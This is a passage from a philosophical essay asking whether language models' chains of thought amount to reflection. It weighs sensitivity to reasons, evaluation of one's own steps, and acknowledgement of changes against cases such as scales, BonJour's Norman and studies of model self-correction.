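| A model doing a long calculation follows a wrong figure inserted into its steps | A change in the question, but also an error in the steps | Somewhat, perhaps regularly | It works through steps without examining them |
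| A person has thought for years about torture, and no argument would now persuade her that it is permissible | Nothing | Not at all | Apparently yes |
| Kitchen scales show the correct weight of whatever is on them | Any change in the weight | Fully, within their range | No |

The sum in the first row is what Nagel calls overlearned. Most adults don't work out 2 + 3 either, because they have repeated it so often that the answer comes at once. She adds that an instant answer can compress reasoning that someone once did in stages and could still spell out. That person has reflected on such sums before but isn't doing so now.

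The table is evidence against any simple link between sensitivity and reflection, because the scales are the most sensitive and don't reflect, while the person with the conviction isn't sensitive at all and apparently does reflect.

Requiring no sensitivity fits her case but is too permissive. A model that already has the answer and writes plausible steps leading to it would count as reflecting, and so would someone reciting a memorized argument. Requiring only some sensitivity is little better. A bookkeeper who would notice a wrong total only if it were printed in red isn't checking the accounts, just as Fischer and Ravizza's shoplifter isn't adequately responsive to reasons if only a green hat would stop him. Requiring full sensitivity would rule out everyone, since even Fei, with her nearly perfect record, sometimes makes mistakes.

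That leaves the regular pattern. It allows for slips and excludes the bookkeeper, but it also seems to exclude the person with the conviction.

### Is sensitivity necessary?

For reflection in the strict sense, the argument that it is runs as follows:

1. To examine a step is to ask whether it is right, with "no" as a possible answer.
2. If a process would keep the step whatever the reasons against it, "no" is not a possible answer for that process.
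3. So such a process isn't examining the step.
4. A process that does reject steps, but rejects sound ones as readily as unsound ones, isn't finding out whether they are right either.
5. So examining a step requires verdicts that vary with the reasons in a regular way.

The fourth premise applies to some real models, such as Theron's Llama, which went back over correct steps about as often as wrong ones.

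The argument is about the model's verdicts on steps in its reasoning. When an answer is overdetermined, the model can examine its reasoning, reject an inserted error, and give the same answer anyway. Its verdict on the step does change, because it rejects the bad step and would have accepted a good one. Overdetermination is therefore an objection only to measuring reflection by counting changed answers.

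The firm conviction needs a similar reply. Suppose the person reads a new defence of torture each year. She grants that one author has the facts right, finds a flaw in another's analogy, and once gave up an argument of her own because a critic had refuted it. Her conclusion never changes, but her assessments of particular arguments change for good reasons, which is enough to say that she is examining the arguments. If she would have dismissed each of them in the same words whatever it said, it seems much less natural to call what she does reflection, however long she spends on it.

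This doesn't fully save the argument, because she may still not be examining the conviction itself. A defender of the necessity claim should probably accept this point. She reflects on the arguments about torture but treats its wrongness as settled, which may be perfectly reasonable.

A more basic objection concerns the first premise. Kornblith uses "reflection" for thinking about one's own beliefs, whether or not the thinking could uncover a mistake. In that sense people can reflect with no sensitivity at all, and he thinks they sometimes come close. Ordinary activities suggest a way to decide whether reflection requires sensitivity. Someone who searches a drawer for keys that are in another room is still looking for them, so looking doesn't require a real chance of success. But someone who wouldn't notice the keys if they were lying in the open drawer isn't looking for them. By the same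 standard, someone who misses an error because it is too well hidden can still be checking, but someone who would never notice any error isn't.

The case for necessity is weaker if reflecting only means working through one's beliefs. The later steps must still depend on the earlier ones, since otherwise the model is only reciting, but they don't have to test whether the earlier steps were right. PaLM's arithmetic about the apples would count as reflection in this sense, and so would reasoning from an inserted error to the wrong answer that follows from it.

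### Is sensitivity sufficient?

The argument that sensitivity is enough has fewer steps:

1. To reflect on reasons is to let them determine one's conclusion.
2. If a process regularly changes its conclusion when the reasons change, and keeps it when only the wording or an unsupported claim changes, then reasons determine its conclusion.
3. So such a process reflects.

An unsupported claim changes the answers of models that follow inserted errors, so these models fail the second premise and are not counterexamples to this version. They do refute a cruder version, on which any answer that depends on the written reasoning is reflective.

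The scales are a counterexample to the first premise. Kornblith discusses a human one, Laurence BonJour's example of Norman, who is clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. One morning Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. His power is reliable, so his belief would have been different if the President had been elsewhere, but he hasn't reflected on anything.

BonJour used the case of Norman to argue that a belief is justified only if the believer has reflected on it. Kornblith shows that this can't be right, because someone who reflects and concludes that their evidence is good has formed a new belief, which would itself need reflection, and so on. He makes the same point against Frankfurt, since a desire that endorses another desire would need its own endorsement. But the regress only undermines the claim that justification requires reflection. Norman still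 has a reliable belief that he hasn't reflected on, so critics can still use his case to argue that reliability isn't sufficient for justification.

In a reply to Kornblith, Boghossian says he doesn't see how making a creature's hard-wired algorithm slightly more complex, and its interaction with the environment "more sensitive", could turn mechanism into reasoning. Kornblith answers that philosophers greatly exaggerate the contrast between mechanism and reasoning, because human minds are mechanisms too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that people reason by non-mechanical means, but it doesn't show that scales reflect, because some mechanisms could reflect while others don't. We'd then need to know what distinguishes them.

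One promising way to distinguish the scales from a careful cook is by the reasons they respond to. If someone leaves a note beside the scales warning that their spring is worn, the scales will show the same figure as before, but a careful cook would distrust it. The note bears on the reliability of the weighing process itself, and a process that takes such reasons into account is at least partly examining its own steps. Fleig-Goldstein relies on a similar thought in proposing to judge an AI system by how it adapts when its own limitations change.

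Even this is easy to mechanise, since many digital scales display a warning when the battery runs low. But the warning responds to one fixed condition that a designer anticipated. Millière and Buckner report a relevant distinction between computations tied to particular contents and procedures that work the same way whatever the content. The cook, by contrast with the scale, can use the note about the spring, a friend's remark that the flour looks like too much, or the memory of last week's flat cake. Whether this ability is general enough to count as reflection is probably a matter of degree.

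### Evaluating one's steps and admitting changes

These cases suggest that a process reflects in the strict sense only if it also evaluates its own steps and those evaluations respond to reasons in a regular way. Scales fail this requirement because they evaluate nothing, and a gullible model fails it because it accepts whatever is in its text.

*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a practical counterpart to this distinction. It treats an ordinary chain of thought as a kind of self-explanation, and loops in which a model criticises and revises its own output as a second layer on top. How much the second layer helps depends on the task, the model, the quality of the feedback and whether anything outside the model can confirm an error.

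Chen and colleagues tried directly prompting models to evaluate their reasoning more fully. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the reasoning off after that answer, and prompted the model to ask why it had gone wrong, what it could have done instead and how to change its strategy. The models then reached the right answer in 43 cases. This suggests that they could often evaluate their steps and usually didn't. But the researchers tried the prompts only on wrong answers, and prompting a model to ask why it went wrong is a strong hint that its answer is wrong. The prompts also need testing on right answers, because in Theron's experiment doubt led models to abandon correct solutions too.

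Some philosophers would also require the process to acknowledge its changes. On Robert Brandom's account, someone who gives a reason takes on a commitment, which they must defend or withdraw when it conflicts with something else they accept. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied this standard to one conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Claude argued against banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends, partly because they give some users "genuine comfort". Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that these AI partners worsen mental health. Claude agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claim and make a ban easier to defend, but it discussed only what would follow *if* the data showed such harm and never withdrew the claim about comfort.

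Muhammad concludes that the model is better at describing how a rational speaker would revise a view than at revising its own. One conversation is weak evidence for this, and the model's caution seems reasonable. A person told to suppose that a study exists would also answer conditionally, without giving up a belief about the real world.

The stronger objection to requiring acknowledgement is that evaluation needn't be put into words. A pianist hears a wrong note and adjusts the next phrase, and a writer deletes a bad sentence without explaining why. Phan and colleagues' critique vector is some evidence that models can also register an error without mentioning it. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) traces how an instruction to think deeply or quickly first shifts a model's internal activations, then shifts probability between words that signal a change of direction and words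 that sum up, and finally alters the chance of a marker such as "Wait". The paper describes this as a progression from latent monitoring to overt self-reflection. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the trace starts with an instruction rather than an error. It shows that internal changes precede the word "Wait", but not that the model has judged a particular step to be bad.

If a model can evaluate its steps without saying so, reflection doesn't require acknowledgement. Acknowledgement isn't enough for reflection either, since models can report mistakes they haven't made. It still matters for what Nagel thinks is the main purpose of reflection, because other people can correct only the steps they can see. If a model evaluates its steps silently, it may be reflecting, but other people lose most of the benefit.

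### Receptivity and reactivity again

Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity than reactivity so that weak-willed people still count as responsible. Reflection gives a different and arguably better reason for the same asymmetry. Examining a step mainly means finding out whether there is reason to reject it, which is an exercise of receptivity. Someone who keeps using a favourite argument in public after seeing clearly that it fails is behaving badly, but they have still reflected well on the argument.

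This receptivity is narrower than theirs, because it concerns reasons for and against one's own steps. A model could respond regularly to changed premises and still respond poorly to such reasons. The models in Wu and colleagues' study were much better at catching planted errors than their own, so they would fall short where examining a step is most useful.

It is harder to say how much reactivity reflection needs. It needs some, because otherwise a process that marked steps as bad but always built on them anyway would count as examining them *in order to improve* them, which seems wrong. One might want more for belief. A person can know they should leave a party and still stay, but it is hard to make sense of someone who sincerely judges that a sum is wrong and goes on believing the total. Recognising that a belief is mistaken seems to involve giving it up, at least for the moment, so receptivity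 without reactivity should be rare in a believer.

A language model's answer need not express a belief in this sense, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, DeepSeek-R1 suspected that Fan and colleagues' formulas lacked information but seldom abstained. Even those few abstentions would meet Fischer and Ravizza's weak standard for reactivity, provided that the missing information was the model's reason for abstaining. By that standard, the model examined the questions but mostly failed to act on what it found.
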